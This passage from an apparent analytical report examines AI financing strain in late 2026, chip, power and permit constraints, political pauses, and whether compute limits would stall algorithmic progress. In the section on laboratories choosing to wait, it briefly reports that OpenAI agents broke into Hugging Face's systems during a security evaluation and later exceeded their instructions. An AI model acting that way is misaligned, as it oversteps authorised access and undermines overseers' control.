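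The trouble reached larger companies at the end of the month. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon all said they would keep spending heavily, and on 29 October Alphabet's shares fell about 12 percent, their worst day on record. Late the next day S&P lowered its outlook on Meta from "stable" to "negative". It kept Meta's rating at AA−, which is very high, but warned that the company's debts, including its data-centre leases, could rise from about a tenth of a year's earnings in 2025 to more than a full year's earnings as soon as 2027.

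OpenAI was trying to raise money at the same time. Ma (2026), in *AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street*, relays a Financial Times report that the company had cut its target from $30 billion to $20 billion and its expected valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Investors had by then committed about $11 billion. The $10 billion reduction is less than three months of OpenAI's cash burn, and the company had ten times that amount in the bank, so the cut didn't force it to buy less compute in 2026. But the cut showed that OpenAI couldn't raise as much as it wanted at the valuation it wanted, which is a warning because it needs much more money by 2030.

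Other companies hurried to raise money while they could. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds the day after reporting a cash surplus, its first bond sale since 2017. SpaceX arranged $40 billion of debt, and Meta announced plans to sell $95 billion of shares. A committee of Meta's board said it was prudent to act "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market". In June Oracle had said it would issue no more debt in 2026, but on 2 November it announced plans to raise $20 billion from shares and bonds.

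Each of these decisions makes sense for the company making it, but together they bring forward the shortage the companies fear, because the companies all ask the same investors for money in the same few weeks. A large European bank told Bloomberg that it was nearing its lending limit for the sector. A bank in that position may turn away a sound borrower because it already has too many similar loans.

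### November: a sell-off and a record listing

On 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4 percent. Firmus, an Australian neocloud, had already withdrawn its planned share sale in October. The chief executive of Nebius now described some sources of capital as "temporarily closed".

Some of the selling happened because the election results had raised the prospect of tighter limits on data centres, rather than because of debt.

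Anthropic listed in the middle of this, on 19 November. In early October investors thought it might be worth up to $2 trillion, but after the fall of 5 November they were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. It still sold shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and raised $81.3 billion. A private sale brought in another $26 billion. According to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026), investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available. The shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on their first day, while the wider market fell more than 2 percent (Gulf News, *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*).

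Investors gave Anthropic more than five times the amount OpenAI was still struggling to raise. With its earlier reserves, Anthropic now had well over $200 billion, enough to pay for about two years of its five largest compute agreements even with no revenue. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that the companies' valuations "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another".

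The optimism lasted less than a week. By 25 November, Anthropic's shares were trading well below $83. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* describes investors punishing disappointing results and hardly rewarding good ones. Shares in the server maker HPE fell 16 percent even though it raised its revenue forecast. Some of CoreWeave's bonds yielded almost 18 percent. The cost of insuring against default reached record highs for Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave, although Alphabet's was still much lower than CoreWeave's.

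### Lenders told borrowers apart

Reuters analysed 110 bonds maturing between 2029 and 2033 to test whether borrowing costs had risen for everyone in the AI industry, as they would have after a general loss of faith in AI. The analysis, published in CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*, measured each bond's spread, which is the extra yield investors demand compared with a very safe investment. The table shows how much spreads rose in the three months to early December.

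| Borrower | Median rise in spread (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
| Chip makers | 0.30 |
| Data-centre projects | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| CoreWeave (unsecured bonds) | 5.57 |

Oracle is a hyperscaler, like the companies in the first row, but its debts are very large compared with the cash it generates. Lenders seem to have cared more about this ratio than about Oracle's line of business.

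The pattern is even clearer in two data-centre projects. Black Pearl Compute leases its data centre to Amazon, and the spread on its bonds rose by 0.61 points. Galaxy's Helios campus has CoreWeave as its tenant, and the spread on its bonds rose by 2.90 points. Both borrowers own buildings full of AI equipment, and the main difference investors could see was which company would pay the rent.

AI-related borrowing still passed $500 billion for the year. That total includes the busy summer, so it doesn't show how much lending slowed after October. But lenders remained willing to finance hyperscalers, and James Martin, a credit strategist at the bank SMBC, said investors were also still comfortable with projects further from completion, as long as those projects paid them more.

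Lenders also accept much lower interest rates on secured loans. CoreWeave said in November that it planned to avoid further unsecured borrowing at such yields through 2027. It expected to pay 7 to 7.5 percent on its next loan, which would be secured by chips and cover more than 90 percent of the spending it was meant to finance. If CoreWeave borrowed the remaining tenth at 17.5 percent, its average rate would be about 8.3 percent, compared with about 7.5 percent if it borrowed that tenth at June's rate of 9.675 percent. The collapse of its bonds therefore adds less than one percentage point to the average interest rate on borrowing for a new data centre, as long as lenders keep trusting the value of the chips and the contracts behind them.

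### The price of renting a chip

Falling rental prices in November gave some reason to doubt the value of the chips. An hour on an Nvidia B300, one of the company's most advanced chips, cost $7.72 at the end of October and $7.19 about a month later, a fall of 7 percent, according to an index cited in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The price of the slightly older B200 fell 8.8 percent between 8 and 24 November.

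Prices for long contracts, which matter more to lenders, may have fallen further, according to buyers who spoke to The Information and were cited by the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews. One executive said that prices for multi-year rentals of some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30 to 40 percent in a few weeks. Another had just signed leases of three to five years at up to 20 percent below October's average. At an in-person trading event for chip contracts, 59 percent of participants wanted to sell and 23 percent wanted to buy. These are a few people's experiences in a market where most prices are private. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* also cites brokers who said that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to pass on rented servers they no longer needed.

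Weak demand for AI is one possible explanation. Another is a US rule, announced on 16 November, that restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Operators in Asia suddenly had to find new customers, and Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* reports that thousands of B300s came up for sale. If the rule was the main cause, the chips will move to other users, and their sale doesn't mean that demand for AI has fallen.

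The rule can't fully explain the price drop, because B300 rental prices had already begun to fall in October. Even after the fall, B300s cost 58 percent more to rent than a year earlier, when an hour cost $4.55. If the industry had far more chips than anyone could use, year-old chips would be getting much cheaper as newer ones came out. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, still thought the world had built much too little computing infrastructure. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, thought prices had further to fall if the reports were right.

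### Was it a reversal?

For the loop to reverse, something it depends on has to shrink and cause more shrinkage. By early December, prices had fallen a long way, and companies that relied on credit were finding it harder to grow. But no published figure suggested that total AI spending or the compute in service had gone down. Hyperscalers still planned to spend at least a quarter more in 2027 than in 2026, and Microsoft had said its capital spending would accelerate. Even the unsold servers show that compute was growing, though perhaps faster than demand.

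This is weaker evidence than it looks, because spending responds slowly. The hyperscalers announced their plans at the end of October, before most of the November sell-off. Chips already on order would have kept the stock of compute growing in December even if every lender had stopped lending in October, much as British railway building continued after share prices fell. An AI downturn that began in autumn 2026 would probably not show up in figures for installed chips until well into 2027.

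A reversal is most likely to start among the neoclouds. If rents fell, their chips would be worth less as collateral, as in Kiyotaki and Moore's model, so they could borrow less at 7 percent and would have to borrow more at 17 percent. The industry's compute would not shrink, however, if a hyperscaler took over a failed neocloud's chips.

The hyperscalers could even benefit. Levine argues that scarce capital and local opposition would act as arms control between them, because each could spend less without falling behind. With fewer new data centres, they could charge more for the compute they already have. Their profits would be safer, but laboratories would get less compute for their money, which would slow the investment loop.

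Both laboratories hold so much cash that a reversal there would have to begin with their customers. Anthropic could also cut its large research budget before it ran short of money, though that would slow its progress. It had already postponed training its next generation of models until January for safety reasons, and Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) suggested that shareholders might welcome the savings.

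By then investors' mood was improving a little. OpenAI's funding round was still open because the company had given investors more time. Early in 2027 Anthropic will be free to leave its agreement to rent chips from SpaceXAI, which costs about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. If Anthropic stays even though rents have fallen, it must expect to need the chips. If it leaves, SpaceXAI will have to find new customers in a market that already has more sellers than buyers.

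## Which physical supplies and political decisions does the loop depend on?

AI development depends on chips, electricity, new buildings and permission to build and sell. Most of these limit how fast computing power can grow, so a shortage slows the loops but leaves developers with the computing power they already have. Losing permission can do more damage. If a government banned a model that already had paying customers, its developer would lose revenue at once and have less money for chips the next year.

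Analysts disagree about which limit mattered most in late 2026. Adam Levine argued in a Barron's article republished by Mint that the bottleneck had moved from equipment and energy to capital and politics. But forecasts for data centres suggest that slow construction was still delaying far more capacity than politicians were.

### Chips and memory

Money can't buy computing power until chips are delivered, so a chip shortage holds back both the investment loop and the experiments in the research loop. In spring 2026, demand was growing faster than supply, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). The world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, yet Anthropic and others were tightening usage limits. Rents for four-year-old Nvidia H100 chips were rising, although old chips normally get cheaper. Rental prices fell in November, which suggests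 that the shortage has eased a little since spring.

Supply grew this fast partly because factories switched to AI from other products. Before ChatGPT came out in 2022, the industry was already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. Switching is quick, but a factory can do it only once. One analyst cited by Second Thoughts expects AI to use more than half of the world's DRAM output, the main working memory in computers, in 2026 and 69 percent in 2027. At that point, taking all the remaining memory from laptops, phones and other products would give AI only 45 percent more (1 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 1.45). The shortage is already making laptops and phones more expensive.

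Further growth then depends on new factories, which take years to build. Better algorithms can help sooner, because they get more out of the chips that companies already have. Amazon and Alphabet design their own AI chips, which makes them less dependent on Nvidia, but they still depend on factories to make those chips.

Most advanced chip factories are in Taiwan, the one place where a supply problem could reverse the loop worldwide. A war or blockade there would stop most new chip deliveries, and no other country could replace them within a year or two. Existing chips would keep running, but their number would shrink as they broke.

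### Electricity and grid connections

The loop depends on electricity because AI developers need it to earn revenue from their chips and run experiments on them. Goldman Sachs expects American data centres to need 66 gigawatts (GW) of power in 2027, up from 31 GW in 2025, according to CoinGape's *Goldman Sachs Warns Democratic Wins Could Threaten 45% of US Data Center*. The bank thinks only 50 to 60 percent of planned capacity will start on schedule, and some projects face a wait of up to seven years for a grid connection.

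A late power connection is expensive if the chips have already arrived. An analyst at the energy research firm Enverus estimates in Morning Energy's *Election Aftershocks* (2026) that each megawatt of delivered hardware costs $8.4 million to $14.7 million if it goes without power for a year. For a 100-megawatt site, that is roughly $0.8 to $1.5 billion. Before construction, a developer has usually spent less than $1 million per megawatt, so it makes sense to pursue several sites and drop the ones that are held up.

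Grid queues are misleading because developers also apply for sites as backups. Developers in Texas have asked for 474 GW of new connections, more than five times the most power the state's grid has ever delivered at once. The head of the state's utility regulator said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). If sites become harder to get approved, developers will apply for more backups, and the queue may grow even while construction slows.

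The main substitute for a grid connection is an on-site power plant, usually burning gas. About half of the data center capacity planned in Texas would generate its own power. But a large plant takes two to three years to build, even on an optimistic estimate, and needs its own permits.

Utilities will also reserve power for customers who commit to paying for it. Eight of the ten contracts that Enverus compared charge for 70 to 90 percent of the agreed power for 10 to 20 years, whether or not the customer uses it. From January, Virginia will require 14-year commitments and collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or as much as $1.5 billion for a 1 GW campus. Data-centre owners will need to replace their chips several times in those 14 years. These contracts protect households from paying for unused power lines, but they leave data-centre owners with another bill they can't cut in a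 downturn.

### Longer waits at larger scales

The more computing power a laboratory wants, the longer it has to wait, because it runs into slower parts of the supply chain. Epoch AI estimated these waits in 2025:

| Laboratory's investment in compute | What it has to wait for | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
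| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time an expansion takes. Epoch AI expects this to slow growth because investors don't want to spend a thousand times as much at once. They would rather fund a smaller expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next, and each round takes longer than the last.

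OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. With the longer waits, Epoch AI estimated that it would get there in about 2035.

A simplified calculation gives much the same result. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes a little over five rounds of 2.2-fold growth, or a little over five years if each round takes a year. If instead the first round takes one year and each tenfold increase in compute adds a year to the length of a round, the last round takes about 2.8 years, the average is 1.9, and the whole process takes about ten years.

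The result depends heavily on how much longer the waits get, and Epoch AI gives inconsistent figures for this. It usually adds a year for each tenfold increase, but in its closing caveat it uses eight months and says the true figure might be four. Companies can also shorten some waits. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and a developer can apply for permits before it has the money to build.

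The assumption that investors wait for results is a more serious problem, because by 2026 they often didn't. Anthropic had agreed to buy roughly $800 billion of future compute, many times its yearly revenue, before it could know what the first of those data centres would earn. If companies order several rounds ahead, long waits need not slow growth much, but the companies have to guess demand further into the future. If they guess too high, they are left with chips they can't use and the bills for them, so long waits could cause a sharper reversal later instead of slower growth now.

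### Running out of GDP

No supplier can remove the limit that Basil Halperin calls "running out of GDP". The table shows how soon the United States would reach it if AI investment's share of GDP doubled each year. The calculations start from two of the estimates in the chapter on earlier booms.

| Starting share of GDP | After 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
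| 1.4% (hyperscalers, 2025) | 2.8% | 5.6% | 11.2% | 22.4% |
| 3.5% (all data centres, computers and software) | 7% | 14% | 28% | 56% |

The second row passes half of GDP in the fourth year, and the first passes it in the sixth. An economy couldn't spend that much on computers and still feed and house people. American companies can raise money abroad, but the world economy is about four times as large as the American one, so foreign money would allow just two more years of doubling.

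The limit is much further away at the growth rate that companies are planning. If hyperscalers raise their spending by 25 percent a year, the smallest increase they plan for 2027, and the economy grows by 5 percent a year in current dollars, their spending would take about 16 years to rise from 3 percent of the economy to half of it. Practical limits would slow the spending long before then.

Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and economic growth as possible limits on future computing power. Of the three, only economic growth is not yet a constraint. Even without faster growth, computing power could keep expanding if chips kept getting cheaper, because a fixed share of GDP would buy more of it every year.

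### Permission to build: the Texas freeze

Texas is expected to have 25 to 30 percent of American data-centre capacity by 2030, so a pause there matters more than a ban in any one town. On 3 August 2026 the state's grid operator, ERCOT, began auditing connection requests and stopped approving large new ones. Developers could still plan to generate their own power until 21 September, when the state's environmental regulator also stopped issuing them air and other permits.

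Greg Abbott, the Republican governor who ordered the freeze, had earlier encouraged the industry. He lost his bid for re-election on 3 November, and the environmental regulator resumed normal reviews two weeks later. The first new permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. The grid approvals were still on hold in early December. ERCOT aimed to finish its reports by 10 December, and the state's utility regulator was due to discuss them a week later.

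The permits may soon stop again. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Abbott, takes office on 19 January and has promised a new pause until the legislature passes protections for residents. Its session ends on 31 May, and new rules might not take effect until September.

### What the midterms changed

In the 2026 midterm elections, Democrats won both chambers of Congress and took at least five governorships from Republicans, including those of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a count by the monitoring project Data Center Watch, which found that 32 of 34 winning governors supported stronger regulation of data centres and 12 of them supported bans or moratoriums. According to Morning Energy, voters backed limits on data centres in 44 of 45 local votes, by similar margins in places that had voted for Donald Trump and for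 Kamala Harris.

The issue's effect on other races is less clear. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but ABC News reported that data centres weren't among the top issues for most voters.

After the vote, Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, added up the planned capacity in states where new governors might order a pause, and Goldman Sachs put the share at about 45 percent. These figures reflect where developers hope to build and don't measure how much capacity a pause would delay.

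Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) suggests that political pauses could delay only a small share of new data center capacity. Developers have announced 300 GW for 2027 to 2030, 77 percent of it in states with Democratic governors. But Rystad expects only 121 GW to open by 2030, and just 16 percent of that still needs approval. A new Texas pause lasting until September would delay about 3 GW, or 2.5 percent of that 121 GW. If pauses lasted another year, they would delay more than 10 GW, and the country would have about 170 GW at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW.

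By comparison, slow construction is already delaying nearly a third of the capacity that Rystad Energy expects for 2027 and 2028 beyond its planned year. This delay is the best evidence against Levine's view that politics has replaced physical supply as the main bottleneck, at least for the next two years.

The outlook for 2028 is less certain. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis just before the vote, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) expected 62 GW to open in 2028 alone, nearly as much as Rystad Energy expects for 2027 and 2028 together. Builders had started on about three-quarters of the capacity due in the largest states in 2027 but less than half of that due in 2028. More building in 2028 means that a long pause could affect more projects.

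Barkin and colleagues distinguish pauses from conditions. If a governor requires a developer to pay for grid upgrades or use less water, the developer can spend the money and go ahead. During a pause, it can only wait or move to another state. Most winning candidates campaigned on making data centres pay their costs, so the lasting result will probably be more expensive computing power. That would slow the investment loop, because each dollar would buy less, but wouldn't stop it.

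Investors reacted the day after the vote, long before it could affect construction. Shares in CoreWeave and Iren, which rent out AI computing, fell about 9 percent and 11 percent respectively, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. A rule that wouldn't delay any of such a company's buildings until 2028 can therefore make it harder for the company to raise money this winter.

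Some investors think a slower pace would help the industry. Stephen Dover, a strategist at the investment firm Franklin Templeton, says in CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* that the restrictions could prevent some investment that might never have earned a good return. That is plausible for speculative projects, which struggle most with long power contracts. It is less clearly true of a pause, which stops any project that needs a permit at the time, whether good or bad.

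### Governments that help

Other political decisions favour data-centre construction. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up environmental reviews and permits for large data centres, and his veto power makes a national moratorium unlikely while he is in office. That power could matter because support for a moratorium now crosses party lines. The Republican senator Josh Hawley backed one after the midterms, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*.

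But federal help can't replace a state permit, and states are reconsidering their own support. Last year Texas estimated that its sales-tax exemption for large data centres would cost $9 billion over six years. Hinojosa wants to end such tax breaks, and the new governor of Georgia plans to review her state's. Losing a tax break would make equipment more expensive to replace, though it wouldn't close an existing data centre. The added expense would slow growth and make a weak company more likely to shrink.

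### Export controls

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, so Chinese laboratories can't buy enough chips even when they have the money. Second Thoughts reports that many Chinese data centres rely partly on smuggled chips and that China has far too little computing capacity to use AI as heavily as Americans do.

China's substitute for imported chips is its own chip industry, which Second Thoughts expects to take many years to catch up. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the export controls encourage China to develop that industry. Second Thoughts replies that China has been doing so for years, and even stops its companies from using imported chips when worse domestic ones are available. The reply is convincing about China's intentions, but the controls could still speed up the industry's development by guaranteeing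 Chinese chip makers more customers.

A government can use export rules to take away computing power that a company already uses. The American rule of 16 November on overseas data centres did this to Chinese companies. The rule could shrink a Chinese laboratory's loop within weeks, even if the world's total computing power stays the same.

### Permission to deploy

Governments can also decide whether a laboratory may use or sell a finished model. A ban on new releases would slow the investment loop without stopping it, because the laboratory could still sell its old models, though competition would push down their prices. A ban on a model already in use would disrupt the loop much more.

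In the earlier worked example, a company with 100 units of compute reinvested 70 percent of its revenue, which bought 35 new units a year and more than replaced the 25 that wore out. If a ban cost it 30 percent of its revenue, it could buy only 24.5 units a year, and its total compute would begin to shrink even if no investors pulled out. The company could offer customers an older model within days, but it would lose those who needed the newer one.

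A ban on using a model inside the laboratory would instead affect the research loop. Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, so losing access to Claude would slow research immediately, even if customers saw no change.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes a law that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed on 30 November. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and outside testers would check the models. Regulators could then block training, internal use or sale if they judged the risks unacceptable.

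Amodei also wants a wait before a new model helps develop its successor. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, and he proposes an initial legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. This would lengthen each cycle of the research loop. In the earlier illustration, with a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, progress could multiply by at most 2.25 a year. If the whole wait is added to each cycle, 14 days lower that maximum to about 2.1 and 90 days to about 1.7. The wait lowers the loop's maximum speed but doesn't change whether it sustains itself.

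### Laboratories that choose to wait

A laboratory can also slow its own work voluntarily. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and delayed its largest planned training run of that type until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company stopped some external tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

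In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after more incidents in which agents went beyond their instructions, the Associated Press reported. Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

These pauses did not visibly hurt OpenAI's revenue run rate, which was higher in October than in August. But customers were paying for models that OpenAI had trained earlier, so any effect of training less would show up later.

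Anthropic's latest delay was a precaution, not a response to a specific incident (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company moved the start of its next large training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. It is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, while smaller research projects continue.

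Amodei wants the industry and governments to slow AI development, but he opposes stopping it, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Világgazdaság reports that OpenAI has also published proposals for slowing the most advanced work. Leading American laboratories are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. A six-week delay would therefore use up an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China, but it could use up a much larger share of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. So a laboratory finds it hard to wait for long unless its rivals also wait.

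During such a pause, the laboratory keeps its chips, staff and knowledge, so progress stalls but doesn't reverse. The laboratory can also restart whenever it likes, unlike a company that has run out of electricity or lost a permit.

### Does slower training weaken the investment loop?

Slower training could strengthen Anthropic's finances at first. Its research compute cost at least $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $230 million a week. Stopping all of it for six weeks would save up to $1.4 billion. The actual saving would be smaller, because other research would continue and Anthropic has to pay for some compute even if it doesn't use it.

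The company might earn more by using its research compute to serve customers. In the same half-year, each dollar of compute for paying customers brought in nearly $7 of revenue, so moving a tenth of the research compute to customers could have brought in up to $4 billion more. That assumes enough people would have bought it at the same price, and the company might well have had to lower its prices to sell that much more.

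The opposite argument is that delaying a model reduces revenue. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 14 points a year, or 1.6 points in six weeks. On the AI Futures curve, revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points, so a laboratory that stays six weeks behind schedule earns about 22 percent less at any given time than it would on schedule. If capability causes only half of revenue growth, the loss is about 12 percent. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, the loss would be $2 billion to $3.7 billion a quarter until the company made up the lost time.

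The savings come first and the losses later, and the losses would eventually be larger if Anthropic never caught up. But the estimate of the losses may be too high, because customers are still finding new uses for existing models, and Anthropic would lose fewer customers to rivals if they slowed down as well. A delay might also prevent an accident that would lead a government to ban the model. Postponing a release is more clearly costly than postponing training, because the laboratory has already paid to develop the model and can't yet sell it. Anthropic has also postponed releasing some advanced models that didn't meet its safety standards.

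Anthropic is better placed to slow down than OpenAI, which still relies on investors who expect growth. If a long pause made those investors doubt that growth, OpenAI could lose far more in funding than it saved on training.

### The dependencies compared

| Dependency | What it supports | How tight in late 2026 | Substitute and time needed | If it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and memory | New compute for both loops | Tight, perhaps easing | New factories, 2 to 5 years | Growth slows; losing Taiwan would shrink compute |
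| Electricity | Use of installed chips | Tight, with long local waits | On-site power, 2 to 3 years | Growth slows |
| Construction | New compute | Tight; many projects late | Faster building, months to years | Growth slows |
| Size of the economy | Investment | Not yet tight | Faster growth or cheaper chips, unknown | Growth slows |
| Permission to build | New data centres | Mostly affects 2028 and later | Another state, a year or more | Growth slows |
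| Export licences | Compute for Chinese laboratories | Very tight | Chinese chips, many years | Can shrink a laboratory's compute |
| Permission to deploy | Revenue and AI's help with research | Loose, but stricter laws are under discussion | An older model, days | Revenue can shrink at once |
| Laboratories' willingness to train | Better models | Several recent pauses | The laboratory can restart at will | Progress stalls |

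## If computing power stopped growing, would AI progress stop?

AI progress would slow if computing power stopped growing, but it probably wouldn't stop at once, because laboratories could keep improving algorithms on the chips they already had. Progress would fade over the following years unless AI researchers could make up for a shortage of experiments. If they could, progress could even accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, and a reversal of the investment loop would do much less damage.

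A first estimate assumes that algorithms keep improving at their present pace. METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Tadepalli uses METR's finding that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and an estimate that better algorithms account for 46 percent of this growth. If compute stopped growing, the time horizon would then double about every 285 days. With his lowest and highest figures for the algorithms' share, 31 and 71 percent, it would double about every 420 and 185 days, respectively.

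But algorithms might not keep improving at their present pace, because researchers use a lot of compute to find better ones. In 2024, OpenAI spent about nine tenths of its research compute on experiments and the rest on final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that Chinese companies and the developers of OLMo 3, a family of openly published models, divide their research compute in a similar way.

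A laboratory could use some of that experimental compute to keep training larger models for a while. Suppose it has 100 units of research compute and uses 10 for its final training run and 90 for experiments. It could double the size of the final run by moving 10 units from experiments. But training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, the final run would need all 100 units after about a year and a half, leaving none for experiments.

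### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

If AI gave a laboratory ten times as much research labour while its compute for experiments stayed the same, the extra researchers could plan experiments more carefully and drop weak ideas before testing them. Or they could spend most of their time waiting for chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts the second possibility among the strongest objections to the idea that research could accelerate on fixed hardware.

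Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. The table shows how much research the laboratory would do compared with before, assuming labour and compute started out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
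| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |

When σ is below 1, research output has a ceiling, which in the second row is twice the original level. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that progress on fixed compute could then accelerate by itself only if existing ideas made new ones so much easier to find that it would accelerate even with human researchers alone. They consider that fairly implausible. When σ is above 1, compute sets no ceiling, and only the rising difficulty of finding new ideas can make the loop fade.

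If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is exactly 1, a compute shortage weakens the loop without setting a ceiling. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) gives compute about two thirds of the weight in research and labour one third. This weighting cuts the return on AI labour, r, to about a third, which is below the threshold for acceleration. Eth and Davidson only halved their range for r to account for limited compute. Dividing it by three would have given about 0.3 to 1.3, mostly within the range where the loop fades.

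### The same data, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices that laboratories had made. They collected 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year, for OpenAI (2016 to 2024), DeepMind (2014 to 2024), Anthropic (2022 to 2024) and DeepSeek (2023 and 2024).

Their method relies on prices. When researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory trying to keep its costs down will use more compute per researcher. The increase is larger when it is easier to replace one with the other. If a 1 percent rise in pay relative to the price of compute leads to a 2 percent rise in compute per researcher, σ is 2.

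The first version of the calculation uses researchers and raw compute as inputs. Its estimate of σ is 2.58, which means that compute and researchers can easily substitute for each other. The second version replaces raw compute with experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and the estimate falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

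Both versions start from the fact that laboratories spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. In the first version, they were replacing people with a cheaper input, because raw compute had become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that a single experiment near that size became more expensive relative to pay. Laboratories spent more on such experiments anyway, which suggests they couldn't do without them.

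It is hard to choose between the two versions. The data for the first is somewhat better. But if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, and it changed it completely. The first result is also less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest. When they calculate compute prices another way, σ drops from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1, though they describe the outcome as qualitatively similar.

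The weakest data is on research compute. Whitfill and Wu had one reported ratio, for OpenAI in 2024, and assumed that every laboratory in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for OpenAI in the same year implies nine times as much for experiments as for final runs, a ratio 27 times as high. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of training. The error wouldn't affect σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, it could distort both results, especially the second, because the assumption fixes the number of large experiments a laboratory can run.

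An experiment inside an AI laboratory would be more convincing. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that such an experiment could vary the amount of AI labour, which would be cheaper than varying the number of people.

### Cheaper experiments

In their Forethought report, Eth and Davidson reply that AI researchers could find ways around a shortage of compute. For years, better algorithms have reduced the compute an experiment needs to reach a given level of capability. The same improvements could also shorten training runs, which would otherwise slow each cycle.

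Better algorithms help less if experiments have to be run at the scale of the best model. Suppose an algorithm halves the compute needed for any level of capability. A laboratory can now repeat last year's experiments with half the compute. But if it uses the same algorithm to train a better model on its full budget, an experiment at that model's scale takes as much compute as before. As Whitfill and Wu point out, better algorithms don't change how many full-scale experiments fit into a research budget.

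Even with a fixed supply of computing power, a laboratory could run more useful experiments if it learned more from small ones. With enough research compute for one full-scale run, it could instead run 1,000 experiments at a thousandth of the size, provided that the results still hold for the large model. If AI researchers learned to make equally good predictions from experiments a tenth of that size, the laboratory could run 10,000 with the same compute. The number of experiments would keep pace with a growing AI workforce only if the researchers kept learning to predict from smaller experiments, because each improvement would raise the number only once.

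### Algorithms that need large training runs

Small experiments are least reliable for algorithms whose benefits grow with scale, and such algorithms may account for most of the progress so far. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible by removing them from small models one at a time.

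Most of the inventions tested each saved less than half the compute. Together they made training 7.9 times as efficient as training an LSTM, the older type of neural network that the Transformer replaced. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlapped.

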